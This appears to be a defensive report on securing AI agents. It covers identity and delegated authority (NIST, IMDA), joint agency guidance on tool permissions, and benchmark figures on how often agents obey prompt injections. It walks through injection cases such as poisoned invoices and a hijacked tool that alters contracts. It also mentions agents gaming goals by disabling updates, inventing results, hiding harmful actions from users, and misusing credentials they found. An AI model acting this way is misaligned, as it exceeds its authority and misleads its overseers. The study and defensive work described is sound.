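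Khoo and colleagues also stress that organisations must adapt the frameworks and accept that some risk will remain. An invented fact, they observe, may be tolerable in marketing copy but unacceptable in a legal document. They let each organisation set its own threshold, as IMDA lets companies judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That flexibility is necessary, but it makes the results depend heavily on whoever fills in the scores. In the paper's example of a research agent, poisoned memory gets the lowest score for likelihood because only an authorised owner can update the memory store. The furniture shop's agent, by contrast, may take notes from every email that a stranger sends. If the shop copied the example's score, it would drop the memory controls from its list.

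## Identity and delegated authority: NIST's work on agents

In the United States, NIST has a project devoted to one of the furniture shop's controls, giving the agent an identity of its own. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of secure systems from commercial products, began the project in February 2026 with a concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper's premise is that companies could manage agents with the identity standards they already use for employees and software.

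Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. Booth and colleagues want to apply both to agents, and they name five areas of interest. Identification should let a company's systems tell agents from people. Authorisation covers how an agent receives its rights and how software enforces them. Delegation links the agent to the particular user it acts for, so that somebody remains accountable. Logging links each action to the agent that took it. The fifth area, data flows, covers recording where prompts and other inputs came from, so that a system can take their origin into account before it allows an action.

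Only tracking data flows would have helped much against the fraudulent invoice, because the agent was genuine and had permission to pay. If the payment system had recorded that the account number came from an email attachment rather than the supplier register, it could have stopped the payment on that basis.

Much of the paper consists of questions to readers, some of them hard. Should an agent's identity be permanent, or last only as long as one task? How can a company apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do? Least privilege is easy to apply to the invoice agent because its steps hardly vary. An agent investigating why supplier costs rose last year might need contracts, emails or shipping records, and the person who sets its permissions cannot know which in advance.

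Another question concerns data that an agent combines from several sources. For example, a manager may have permission to see both taxi receipts and the office calendar. An agent that combines them could reveal that a colleague goes to a hospital every Thursday, even though each permission was reasonable by itself.

The concept paper limits the project to agents inside an organisation that can see and control them and the systems they use. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources, language models on their own, and systems that only look up documents to answer a question. It allows for later work on public-facing agents and those of individuals. This scope is sensible for starting laboratory work, but many companies will also have to deal with agents they did not set up and cannot inspect, such as a customer's agent that places an order with an online shop.

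### Where the work stands

In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, counts over 600 formal responses to the concept paper. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that he described around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached. NIST has since published a summary of the comments. It also decided to cover consumer uses as well as those inside companies.

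That decision brings back part of what the concept paper left out, because a consumer's agent is usually an outsider to the shop or bank it contacts. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on the comments, describes these outside agents as the greater challenge. The company has little or no control over the agent's identity and may mistake it for a person, especially if the customer has given it a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but the work is at an early stage.

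In October NIST followed with ten principles in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should not depend on what it decides to try, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

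The NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide with example designs and lessons from the laboratory. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* says that in September the NCCoE outlined a demonstration in a DevSecOps environment, where developers use automated tools to build, check and release software. In November Galluzzo still referred to the demonstration as a planned project. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis instead of setting another deadline. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

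The project is one of several at NIST. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which promotes industry-led standards and open protocols so that agents can work securely with each other and with outside systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that identity and authorisation are a key area of the initiative. In January, CAISI had also asked the public for advice on securing agents, with a deadline of 9 March, according to *NIST wants your help to secure AI agents* (Monsanto, 2026). This request was separate from the NCCoE's, and the two sets of responses are easy to confuse.

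NIST also plans overlays to SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls, with separate overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems. An overlay selects controls and adapts them to a particular kind of system. Monsanto dates the concept paper for this work to 2025. By November 2026, NIST's initiatives included updates to existing federal cybersecurity guidance and new recommendations on agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Finished overlays could have more practical effect than the tenets, because US federal agencies already must choose their security controls from SP 800-53.

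### How an agent gets its authority

Suppose that the company with the invoice agent follows NIST's advice. When the agent's program starts on a server, it has to prove that it is the program the company installed. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a framework for giving cryptographic identities to running programs, called workloads, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE checks details of the program from outside, such as the machine and account it runs on, against an entry an administrator registered beforehand. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived identity document that the program can show to other systems. The program needs no stored password for this, so nobody can find one in a configuration file.

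SPIFFE identifies the program that is running but not the person it is working for. If forty clerks use the same program, it has the same workload identity for all of them. Each clerk therefore logs in separately through OpenID Connect, a protocol that gives other systems a signed token identifying her.

Next the agent requests an access token from the company's authorisation server using OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting limited access to a system without sharing a password. MCP already uses OAuth as its main method of authorisation. A well-made token would record that the agent is acting for this clerk, specify the accounting system as the only system that should accept it, list the permitted actions and expire after, say, ten minutes.

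A traditional token might list the permitted actions only as "payments", which would cover any amount to anyone. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the token describe the action in detail, such as one payment of £4,800 to a named supplier.

The agent then sends the token with its call to the accounting system. The system checks that the token is genuine and current, was issued for that system, and permits this action. The log can then record that the agent acted on the clerk's behalf. If she had given the agent her password instead, the log would contain only her name, and an investigator could not tell whether she or the agent had requested the payment. NIST reports that people commonly share their credentials with agents. The same problem arises when an agent runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account.

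Access tokens can also be stolen. An ordinary one is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. API keys, the long codes that programs use to access online services, have the same weakness and often stay valid for months. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, they found working credentials and shared access information with each other, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. One defence, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), requires the agent to sign each request with a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens.

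The invoice agent might pass part of its work to a sub-agent, which compares the invoice with the purchase order. It is better for the sub-agent to authenticate under its own identity and receive a new token that covers only those two documents and records that the request began with the clerk. Sharing the main agent's token is easier, but the sub-agent could then also make the payment, and the log would name the wrong agent. Standards bodies are working on a format called Transaction Tokens to carry this information along a chain of calls, so that agents further along the chain can have less authority.

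Tokens should expire when the work is finished. The company may also need to revoke them early, which is often difficult because many systems check a token's signature and expiry time without checking with the authorisation server that it is still valid. If an administrator revokes a ten-minute token after three minutes, such a system will accept it for another seven, during which an agent making one call a second could make 420 more calls. Shorter token lifetimes and checking with the server on each call both reduce the damage, but they add traffic.

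Companies also have to remove an agent's identity once they no longer need the agent. SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across several systems, can create, update and remove agent identities. Without such a process, companies end up with what the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, calls orphaned identities, which remain after the agent is shut down. The report from a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents lists credential revocation among the areas that need more attention, according to ExecutiveGov. Disconnecting one computer may not contain an agent that still has valid access to other online services.

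### What the agent may do in the end

An agent should be allowed to take only actions that its user may take, its role allows and the task needs. This rule combines advice that NIST gives separately, to bind an agent's entitlements to its user, scope its authorisations tightly and reduce authority as it passes from one agent to another. FedScoop makes a similar point about an acquisition specialist who can access several document repositories. An agent that summarises documents in one of them may need to read a specific set of data, but it doesn't need to search the others or change anything.

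In the table below, the clerk has asked the agent to check an invoice against the purchase order and the supplier's contract, correct a wrong reference number on the order, and pay the invoice. A sub-agent compares the invoice with the order.

| Permission | Clerk may | Agent's role allows | Task needs | Agent may | Sub-agent may |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
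| Read the purchase order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Request payment to a registered supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the supplier's contract | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Correct the purchase order | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Email the supplier | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The agent's role includes reading contracts because the finance director also uses the agent. If the system checked only the agent's role, the clerk could learn confidential prices by asking the agent for them. This is a form of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its wide permissions to do something for a person who lacks them. Conversely, the clerk may correct the purchase order but the agent may not, because the company doesn't want the same agent to alter an order and then pay against it.

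The invoice might contain hidden instructions for the agent to email the company's bank details to an outside address. Because the clerk and the agent both normally send emails, only a limit based on the task would block the message.

That protection depends on whether the model or the company decides what the task needs. If the model decides, the hidden text could lead it to treat an email as part of the task. The company could instead define "pay an invoice" as a fixed type of task with a fixed list of permissions, which ordinary software would apply. This would fit the tenet that an agent's permissions should be separate from what it decides to try. Such a definition would be much harder to write for an open-ended task like the investigation of supplier costs, so T is usually the least certain of the three sets.

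The system applies the same rule to the sub-agent, starting from the main agent's effective permission instead of the clerk's. It removes anything outside the sub-agent's role or its part of the task. An intersection is never larger than any of the sets it combines, so authority can only stay the same or shrink along the chain. The sub-agent cannot make a payment here, even if another department uses it to make payments.

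The calculation is useless if the agent can bypass it. An old API key in a shared folder may give the agent access to the contract archive even if the table forbids it. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more privileges. A company would therefore have to look for forgotten keys before relying on the rule.

The company also needs to decide what happens after a refusal. SpruceID, which makes digital identity software, responded to the NCCoE with *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026). In a blog summary of that response, SpruceID proposes that an agent send a structured request for more permission to a human or another authorised agent, with enough information for the approver to understand it out of context. In the contract case, a useful request would name the supplier, the contract and the reason for reading it.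 But if the agent asks too often, people may start to approve everything. NIST compares this with attacks in which criminals repeatedly send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one.

### Singapore's identity rules

IMDA asks for identity management and access controls so that an agent's actions can be traced and controlled. Under its rules, an agent's identity should be unique, tied to an accountable party, listed in a central catalogue and non-transferable. The agent should never have wider access than the human it acts for.

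These rules agree closely with NIST's advice. The ban on transfer matches NIST's warning about shared credentials, and it also bars the invoice agent from lending its identity to the sub-agent. The limit on access is the first set in the intersection. It would stop the clerk from reading the contract through the agent, but it would not stop the agent from correcting the purchase order, because the clerk may do that herself. To prevent that, the company also needs least privilege, which IMDA recommends separately.

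A test like the one at City Developments, with accounts that have different access rights, would find cases where an agent's wide access benefits the wrong user, but it would miss unnecessary permissions that the agent shares with the user.

The access limit is harder to apply when an agent has no immediate user. An agent that checks every new invoice overnight, for example, is not acting for a particular employee. The company would have to name an owner and write down what the agent may do, and the owner's access may be a poor guide. A finance director can see nearly everything, so an agent she owns could comply with the limit and still have far too much access.

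A central catalogue is also difficult to keep when agents exist for only a few seconds. The catalogue may only need to list each type of agent with its owner and permissions, while the logs record individual copies. Each copy would still need its own identifier, because otherwise an investigator could not tell which of several hundred identical agents deleted a file. NIST's question about permanent and temporary identities suggests that the agency had not settled this point in February.

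### Do agents need new standards?

The people who responded to NIST disagree about how much has to change. According to Biometric Update, Galluzzo divides them into an evolutionary camp, which wants to build on existing standards, and a smaller revolutionary camp. In its own posts, NIST also favors building on existing standards. Its main complaint there is that companies are repeating old mistakes, such as sharing passwords and issuing keys that never expire, although standards that address these problems already exist.

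Flanagan (2026) takes a similar view in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, after attending the November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. She writes that much of the discussion about agents was not particularly new, because standards groups have worked on delegation, accountability and privacy for decades. Agents bring back some of the less well resolved problems at greater speed and scale.

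Respondents to CAISI's separate request also widely agreed that basic security principles still apply but need adapting, according to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). On identity, the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the foundation but incomplete for agents. Respondents asked for unique credentials that other systems can verify, limited authorisation, and revocation that works as fast as agents do.

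The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published a white paper on identity and AI in October 2025 as a call to action. In its later response to CAISI, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a mismatch between expectations and what organisations have put in place. Users and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. This mismatch is partly an argument for new features, but it also suggests that organisations could narrow the gap by making fuller use of existing ones.

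Chains of agents are a better argument for new standards. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, an article from the authorisation software company Permit.io, accepts that careful use of OAuth can support one step of delegation, from a user to an agent. But when agent A calls agent B, which then calls service C, C often receives only B's credential, without the user's original request or the limits that applied. In the invoice example, the accounting system might recognise the sub-agent but have no record that a clerk had asked only for a comparison. Permit.io sells products for this problem, but its description of the mechanism is convincing.

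The Kantara Initiative first planned to extend its existing framework of identity risks to agents, but then decided that agents needed a separate one. Biometric Update reports that Kantara did so because agents have no fixed location, may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and can be copied in large numbers. Kantara also describes "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its trust and authorisation levels stay the same. Some of these problems already exist in ordinary software, which can also be copied and can leave behind dormant credentials and forgotten accounts. Identity drift is more distinctive, because a supplier might replace the model behind an agent overnight without changing the agent's name or permissions.

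Some reader comments under NIST's August post go further. One, written on behalf of the company Hushmesh, argues that an agent's identity is only as reliable as the staff, servers and key protection of the organisation behind it. When agents from several organisations work together, each organisation has to trust all the others on these points. The comment calls for new cryptographic links between agents, people and authority, which Hushmesh has been developing for several years. Hushmesh has an obvious commercial interest, but the objection is relevant to the external agents that NIST's concept paper left out.

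Existing standards are probably good enough to begin with for a single company running its own agents with one step of delegation. The case for new standards is much stronger when a request passes through several agents or crosses between organisations. Work on these cases has begun by extending existing standards. An IETF group on workload identity, WIMSE, covers programs that run across several environments, and the November meeting also included an exploratory session on delegation and traceability for agents. More responses favoured building on existing standards than creating new ones, but this does not settle the question because many respondents sell identity products.

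### Permitted and harmful

A correctly identified agent can still cause harm through actions it has permission to take. If the invoice agent pays the same bill twice, both calls may have a valid token, a registered supplier and an amount within the limit. Identity records will help the company find out which agent made the payments and on whose behalf, but a rule against duplicate invoice numbers would have stopped the second payment.

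The same difficulty came up at Authenticate 2026, a FIDO Alliance conference. Biometric Update reports that iProov, which verifies identities by face recognition, is concerned about agents that can show a valid login when nobody has verified the specific intent behind the action. A reader of NIST's August post writes that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Detailed tokens reduce this problem, since a token for one payment of £4,800 cannot pay for anything else. They work less well for writing, because no token can specify in advance every sentence an agent may put in an email.

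Several permitted actions can also add up to something that nobody approved. An agent might have permission to read customer complaints and to publish a newsletter. If it quotes a complaint with the customer's name in the newsletter, each action passes its own check, but the customer never agreed to appear there. According to another comment under NIST's post, a company can lose track of whether an agent is working within the authority it originally received, even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. Asking a person to approve every change of direction would bring back the problem of too many approvals.

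Flanagan asks what better identification of agents means for the people they act for. A log that connects every search, message and payment to both an agent and its user lets an investigator reconstruct a fraud, but it also reduces employees' privacy by giving their employer a detailed record of their working day. The company therefore has to decide who may read the log and how long to keep it.

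## Tool use and permissions: the joint guidance of six cyber security agencies

Agents that do harm with genuine permission are also a central concern of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the joint guidance by ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies. The partners are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May. The agencies wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure operators and companies, and want them to manage agents within their existing security arrangements because an agent is still software running on a network.

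### The five classes of risk

Privilege risks come from the access an agent holds. If an attacker takes control of the agent, or the agent makes a mistake, its permissions determine how much damage can follow. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Access also tends to grow over time, which the agencies call scope creep, and it can spread between agents. If agent A fully trusts agent B, anyone who takes over B can influence A. This class also includes stolen agent credentials.

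Design and configuration risks come from decisions people make while setting up the system. A company may install an outside component without checking its permissions, let its list of allowed commands go out of date, or leave its agents on the same part of the network, where an attacker who breaks into one can reach another.

Behaviour risks concern what the agent does with its access. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. This is specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. Behaviour risks also include misread instructions, deceptive reports and prompt injection.

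The agencies' example of a behaviour risk is an odd fit for that class. A company gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to patch every machine and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, exactly as asked. The attack works because the agent can write to the logs and no software checks whether the insider belongs to the privileged IT group. A team that treated this as a behaviour problem might try to make the model better at spotting suspicious requests, but removing the agent's write access to the logs would be easier and more reliable.

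Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. The most serious is cascading failure, in which one component's fault becomes the next component's input and spreads through the system. In the agencies' scenario, a small coordination flaw makes a group of agents repeatedly revise their plans and hand each other vague tasks. The extra tool calls and messages overload the system, and parts of it fail. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. In this state, one agent selects a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system, compromises another agent and reaches sensitive documents. A cap on repeated planning could have stopped this early, and the agencies recommend limits that interrupt long-running tasks.

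Accountability risks make it hard to establish what happened. Suppose several agents approve a payment together and the payment is wrong. Each agent made part of the decision, the logs are in different places, and the same prompt may produce a different action when an investigator tries it again. Poor records make it harder to find the fault before it causes another wrong payment, even though they didn't cause the first one.

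### How a minor tool can take over a procurement agent

The agencies' scenario for privilege risks also involves most of the other classes of risk. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually start relying on the procurement agent's output. Then an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in that agent's workflow.

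The agencies don't specify the tool, but it could be a currency converter, which normally returns only an exchange rate. The agent's software adds whatever the converter returns to the model's input, so a compromised converter could return an instruction to change a supplier's contract. If the model follows the instruction, the contract system makes the change because the request comes from an agent with permission to edit contracts. The attacker has in effect inherited the agent's privileges, and can also get payments approved without setting off an alert.

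The logs then show a recognised agent using a valid credential to act within its permissions, and may contain nothing that links the change to the converter. The other agents trust the procurement agent, so they treat the altered contract as genuine.

ASD's ACSC and its partners call this a confused deputy problem, in which a trusted agent uses its wide privileges for someone who lacks them. The clerk who asked the invoice agent for confidential prices could get them this way without breaking into the contract system.

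Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C argues that language models are harder to fix in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's NCSC in December 2025. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by separating commands from data, so that the database never runs a customer's name as a command. A language model doesn't separate them, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whether that came from its owner or from a stranger. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He advises limiting what a confused model can do.

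He recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The idea came out of an online discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the procurement agent would have no authority over contracts while reading the converter's output, because the converter has none.

The rule is difficult to apply to the invoice agent, which has to read a supplier's document and then pay from the company's account, something no supplier may do. The company would have to divide the work between two components. One could read the invoice and extract its number and amount. The other, which never receives the invoice's text, could then pay the account listed in the supplier register. A fraudster could still alter the amount, so the company would have to keep comparing it with the purchase order.

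### Why one check at start-up is too few

In the agencies' customer-support scenario, an agent sorts support tickets and calls other software to retrieve account information. The organisation adds an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges and grants broad access when the system starts.

Suppose the system starts at eight in the morning, checks that the agent may use the account functions, and stores the result. At eleven, an attacker takes over the scheduling component and uses it to make the agent change a customer's account details. The account software allows the change because it relies on the result stored at eight. Because the organisation has not separated its agents properly, the attacker can then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

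A check at each call would use the facts as they stood at eleven. Software could look for an open ticket from that customer, compare the requested change with the ticket, and identify which component started the request. A change requested by a scheduling component without a ticket would fail. If security staff withdrew the component's access at ten past eleven, the next check would reflect that, whereas the stored answer might remain in use until somebody restarted the system.

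Checking at every call only whether the agent may use account functions would achieve much less, because the agent still has that permission and would pass each time. The check therefore has to cover the details of each request, as the rule about payees did for the invoice agent. Somebody has to write those rules, and every extra check slows the agent a little.

### Seven controls on tools

ASD's ACSC and its partners arrange their advice by stage, from design and development to deployment and operation. They don't assign each control to one of the five classes, but how a control works usually makes its class fairly clear.

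An allow list of approved tools and versions mainly addresses structural risks. The agencies warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate or similar name. Agents that can use only listed tools will not select the malicious one by mistake. Versions matter because a tool that passed review in March could contain malicious code after an update in April. The list also reduces design and configuration risks if someone keeps it current. It would not have stopped an attacker who compromised the approved version of the currency converter while it was running.

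Neutral tool descriptions also address a structural risk. A model chooses between tools partly by reading their descriptions, and the agencies report that it picks tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A payment tool whose description calls it the fastest and most trusted could be chosen over a plainly described one that suits the task better. Using a standard format without sales language takes little effort and should make the choice of tools more reliable, but a malicious tool can have a plain description too.

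Input checks are mostly a defence against behaviour risks such as prompt injection. The agencies recommend validating everything that enters the agent, including the responses of its own tools. Checks can be strict when the expected response has a fixed form. A currency converter should return a number, and software that rejected anything else would have stopped the procurement attack at the start. Emails and contracts are harder to check because they are written in ordinary language. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can always reword the text, and advises buyers to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

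Separating agents' roles reduces privilege risks because no single agent can do everything. The agencies suggest an orchestrator that assigns work, a reader, and an actuator that carries out actions. If the reader can open suppliers' emails but has no payment tool, a hidden instruction in an email cannot make the reader pay anyone directly. The separation also limits structural risks, but much depends on what the agents pass to each other. If the reader sends the actuator a free-text summary, the summary may include the hidden instruction, so the structured messages that IMDA recommends would be safer.

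The agencies also suggest having several agents approve moderately important actions and adding a human when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, especially if they all run on the same model and the same text can mislead them all.

Expiring delegations address privilege and accountability risks. Under the agencies' rules, an agent may not change its own privileges or start an unapproved delegation without a set expiry time and a record of who granted what. The procurement agent's access would have expired, and someone would have had to justify renewing it. The record would also have helped an investigator see how its access grew. An attack before the expiry can still succeed.

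Checking permissions for each action addresses the design and configuration risk in the customer-support scenario, and it reduces privilege risks if the rules are narrow enough. The agencies want one central decision point for these checks. This keeps the rules consistent and produces a single log, which helps with accountability, but agents cannot safely continue when the decision point fails. For uncertain situations in general, the agencies advise that the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person.

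Isolation limits how far a fault can spread, so it mainly addresses structural risks and poor separation, which the agencies count as a design and configuration risk. In the customer-support scenario, it could have confined the attacker to the support agent. The agencies also want agents to have no write access to logs, which protects accountability and would have prevented the update agent from cleaning up the firewall logs at the insider's request.

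These seven controls protect least directly against behaviour risks. For example, an agent that disables security updates to improve uptime may be using an approved tool, in its proper role, under an unexpired delegation. An explicit rule against disabling updates would stop it, but somebody has to think of the rule first. The agencies recommend such "do-not-do" rules, along with human approval for high-impact actions.

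### How often agents obey injected instructions

The agencies give no figures for how often prompt injection succeeds, but NIST's CAISI produced some of the earlier official figures. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on Anthropic's October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test with simulated office, travel, chat and banking tools. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task but came across data containing an instruction to do something else. CAISI counted the agent as hijacked if it carried out that instruction.

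The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The new attacks worked 81% of the time. Across five malicious tasks, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Developers have replaced this model several times since, so the percentages are out of date, but they show that a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

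CAISI later helped to analyse a large public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Over three weeks, 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models from late 2025. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent performed a specified harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer. If the agent had hidden an urgent email, for example, the user would see only a normal summary of the inbox.

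In all, 8,648 attempts succeeded, about 3% of the total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents with specialised tools, such as those for shopping or finance, were the most vulnerable at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that each of the 13 models failed at least once. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

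Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, because participants could read the conversation before they wrote their attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Few real attackers know that much. But the rates are per attempt, and an attacker can send many emails. If each email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough illustration of why a small percentage can matter to a company whose agent reads thousands of messages.

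*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which 1.8 million attacks on 22 models led to over 60,000 policy violations, also a success rate of around 3%. The two competitions used different rules and models, so the similar rates don't show that security stayed the same.

Newer tests give a wide range of results. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reported on 19 models that worked by typing commands into an isolated computer. The researchers combined 40 ordinary tasks, such as fixing software or organising files, with 56 kinds of attack hidden in files and other material the agent would read. Without defences, attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs, as judged by a model. Several of the models were small or old by then. The lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also misleading because a spending limit cut its runs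 short.

More capable models were not always safer. GPT-5 followed injected instructions in 26.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated these instructions as a legitimate part of the job. It also completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the work was finished would usually not have noticed the attack.

The software around the model also made a large difference. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their basic test software and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Only 102 of the 456 attacks (22%) worked again, so a company can't judge an agent's risk by its model alone.

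Some published attack success rates are probably wrong because of how researchers counted successes. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, audited a benchmark that recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. An agent that ignored the attack still counted as hijacked if the user's own task required the same tool, for example to query a database. When Shaw rescored the same runs by what the agent had asked the tool to do, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. Shaw also found that 39 of the benchmark's 43 attacks had never reached the agent.

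With these faults corrected, Shaw tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a frontier model from 2026, without any defence. One of 43 attacks (2.3%) succeeded. That is encouraging, but with so few attacks the true rate could plausibly be from below 1% to about 12%, and the attacks were not tailored to the model.

### How much the defences help

Nguyen and colleagues also tested five defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten of the tasks where agents were most vulnerable. *NetInjectBench* (2026) compares defences for small, openly available models that manage computer networks. The table shows how often attacks still succeeded in the two tests. The tests use different tasks, models and scoring, so only results from the same test are comparable.

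| Test | Defence | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, most vulnerable tasks | None | 58.2% |
| | Separate models that screen for unsafe content | About 44% |
| | Paraphrasing of incoming text | About 42% |
| | Labels that mark where text came from | About 26% |
| | Instructions to ignore injected commands | 14.3% |
| *NetInjectBench*, strong attacks | Safety instructions only | 37.8% |
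| | A model that judges proposed actions | 15.0% |
| | A fixed allow list of tools | 5.0% |
| | A policy check on each action | None observed |

Nguyen and colleagues found that a prompt-layer control did best, but the other defences they compared also worked on the text, by screening, rewording or labelling it. None of them restricted what the agent could do, so the result does not contradict the usual preference for limits in software. *NetInjectBench* includes both kinds of defence, and there the restrictions on actions did better than the instructions.

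The best results in *NetInjectBench* came from an allow list and a policy check. The allow list worked largely because it blocked the most dangerous tool altogether, which also prevents its legitimate use. The policy check stopped every attack because none carried the authorisation details it required. The check worked as designed, but the test did not cover an attacker who obtains a genuine authorisation or a harmful action that somebody has already authorised.

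Instructions also work better on some models than on others. In *NetInjectBench*, Llama 3.1 8B responded well to them, while Qwen2.5 7B remained vulnerable. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, instructions against injection raised the share of ordinary work that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed by 42 percentage points, probably because it stopped working on the injected tasks. The share fell by 17 points for Gemma 3 12B. Anyone who replaces the model behind an agent would have to test the instructions again.

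Shaw found that having a second model review each tool call stopped no additional attacks on GPT-5.6 Terra and raised the rate of false rejections to 11.5%. Limiting the agent to the tools the user's request required prevented the one successful attack, with little downside. One attack is too few to rank the two methods, but the result fits the case for least privilege.

The figures for text-based defences may also be too favourable, because Nguyen and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks. Shaw cites earlier work in which Zhan and colleagues designed attacks against eight specific defences and succeeded more than half the time. Rewording an attack may get it past a filter or an instruction, but it doesn't help against a fixed rule about payees.

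### Only for low-risk tasks?

ASD's ACSC and its partners give their strictest advice in the introduction to the guidance, where they write that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In the conclusion they are less strict and recommend introducing agents gradually, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that other tasks may follow. Several of their controls, such as temporary credentials for high-impact actions and combined human and agent approval when the stakes are high, also make sense only for riskier work.

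The agencies are cautious because agents may behave unexpectedly, and faults in privileges, design and structure can combine in ways that are hard to foresee. Existing tests only partly reflect real conditions, and small changes in wording can alter their results. Until methods and standards improve, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. They also suggest that companies consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes that have little value. David C similarly argues that a language model may be the wrong choice if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution.

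Many organisations have already gone further than the stricter wording allows. The guidance opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". The payroll agent in IMDA's case study handles a plainly sensitive task. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 62% of organisations said they were experimenting with agents. That figure doesn't show what the agents did or what access they had, so it is better evidence of interest in agents than of disregard for the advice.

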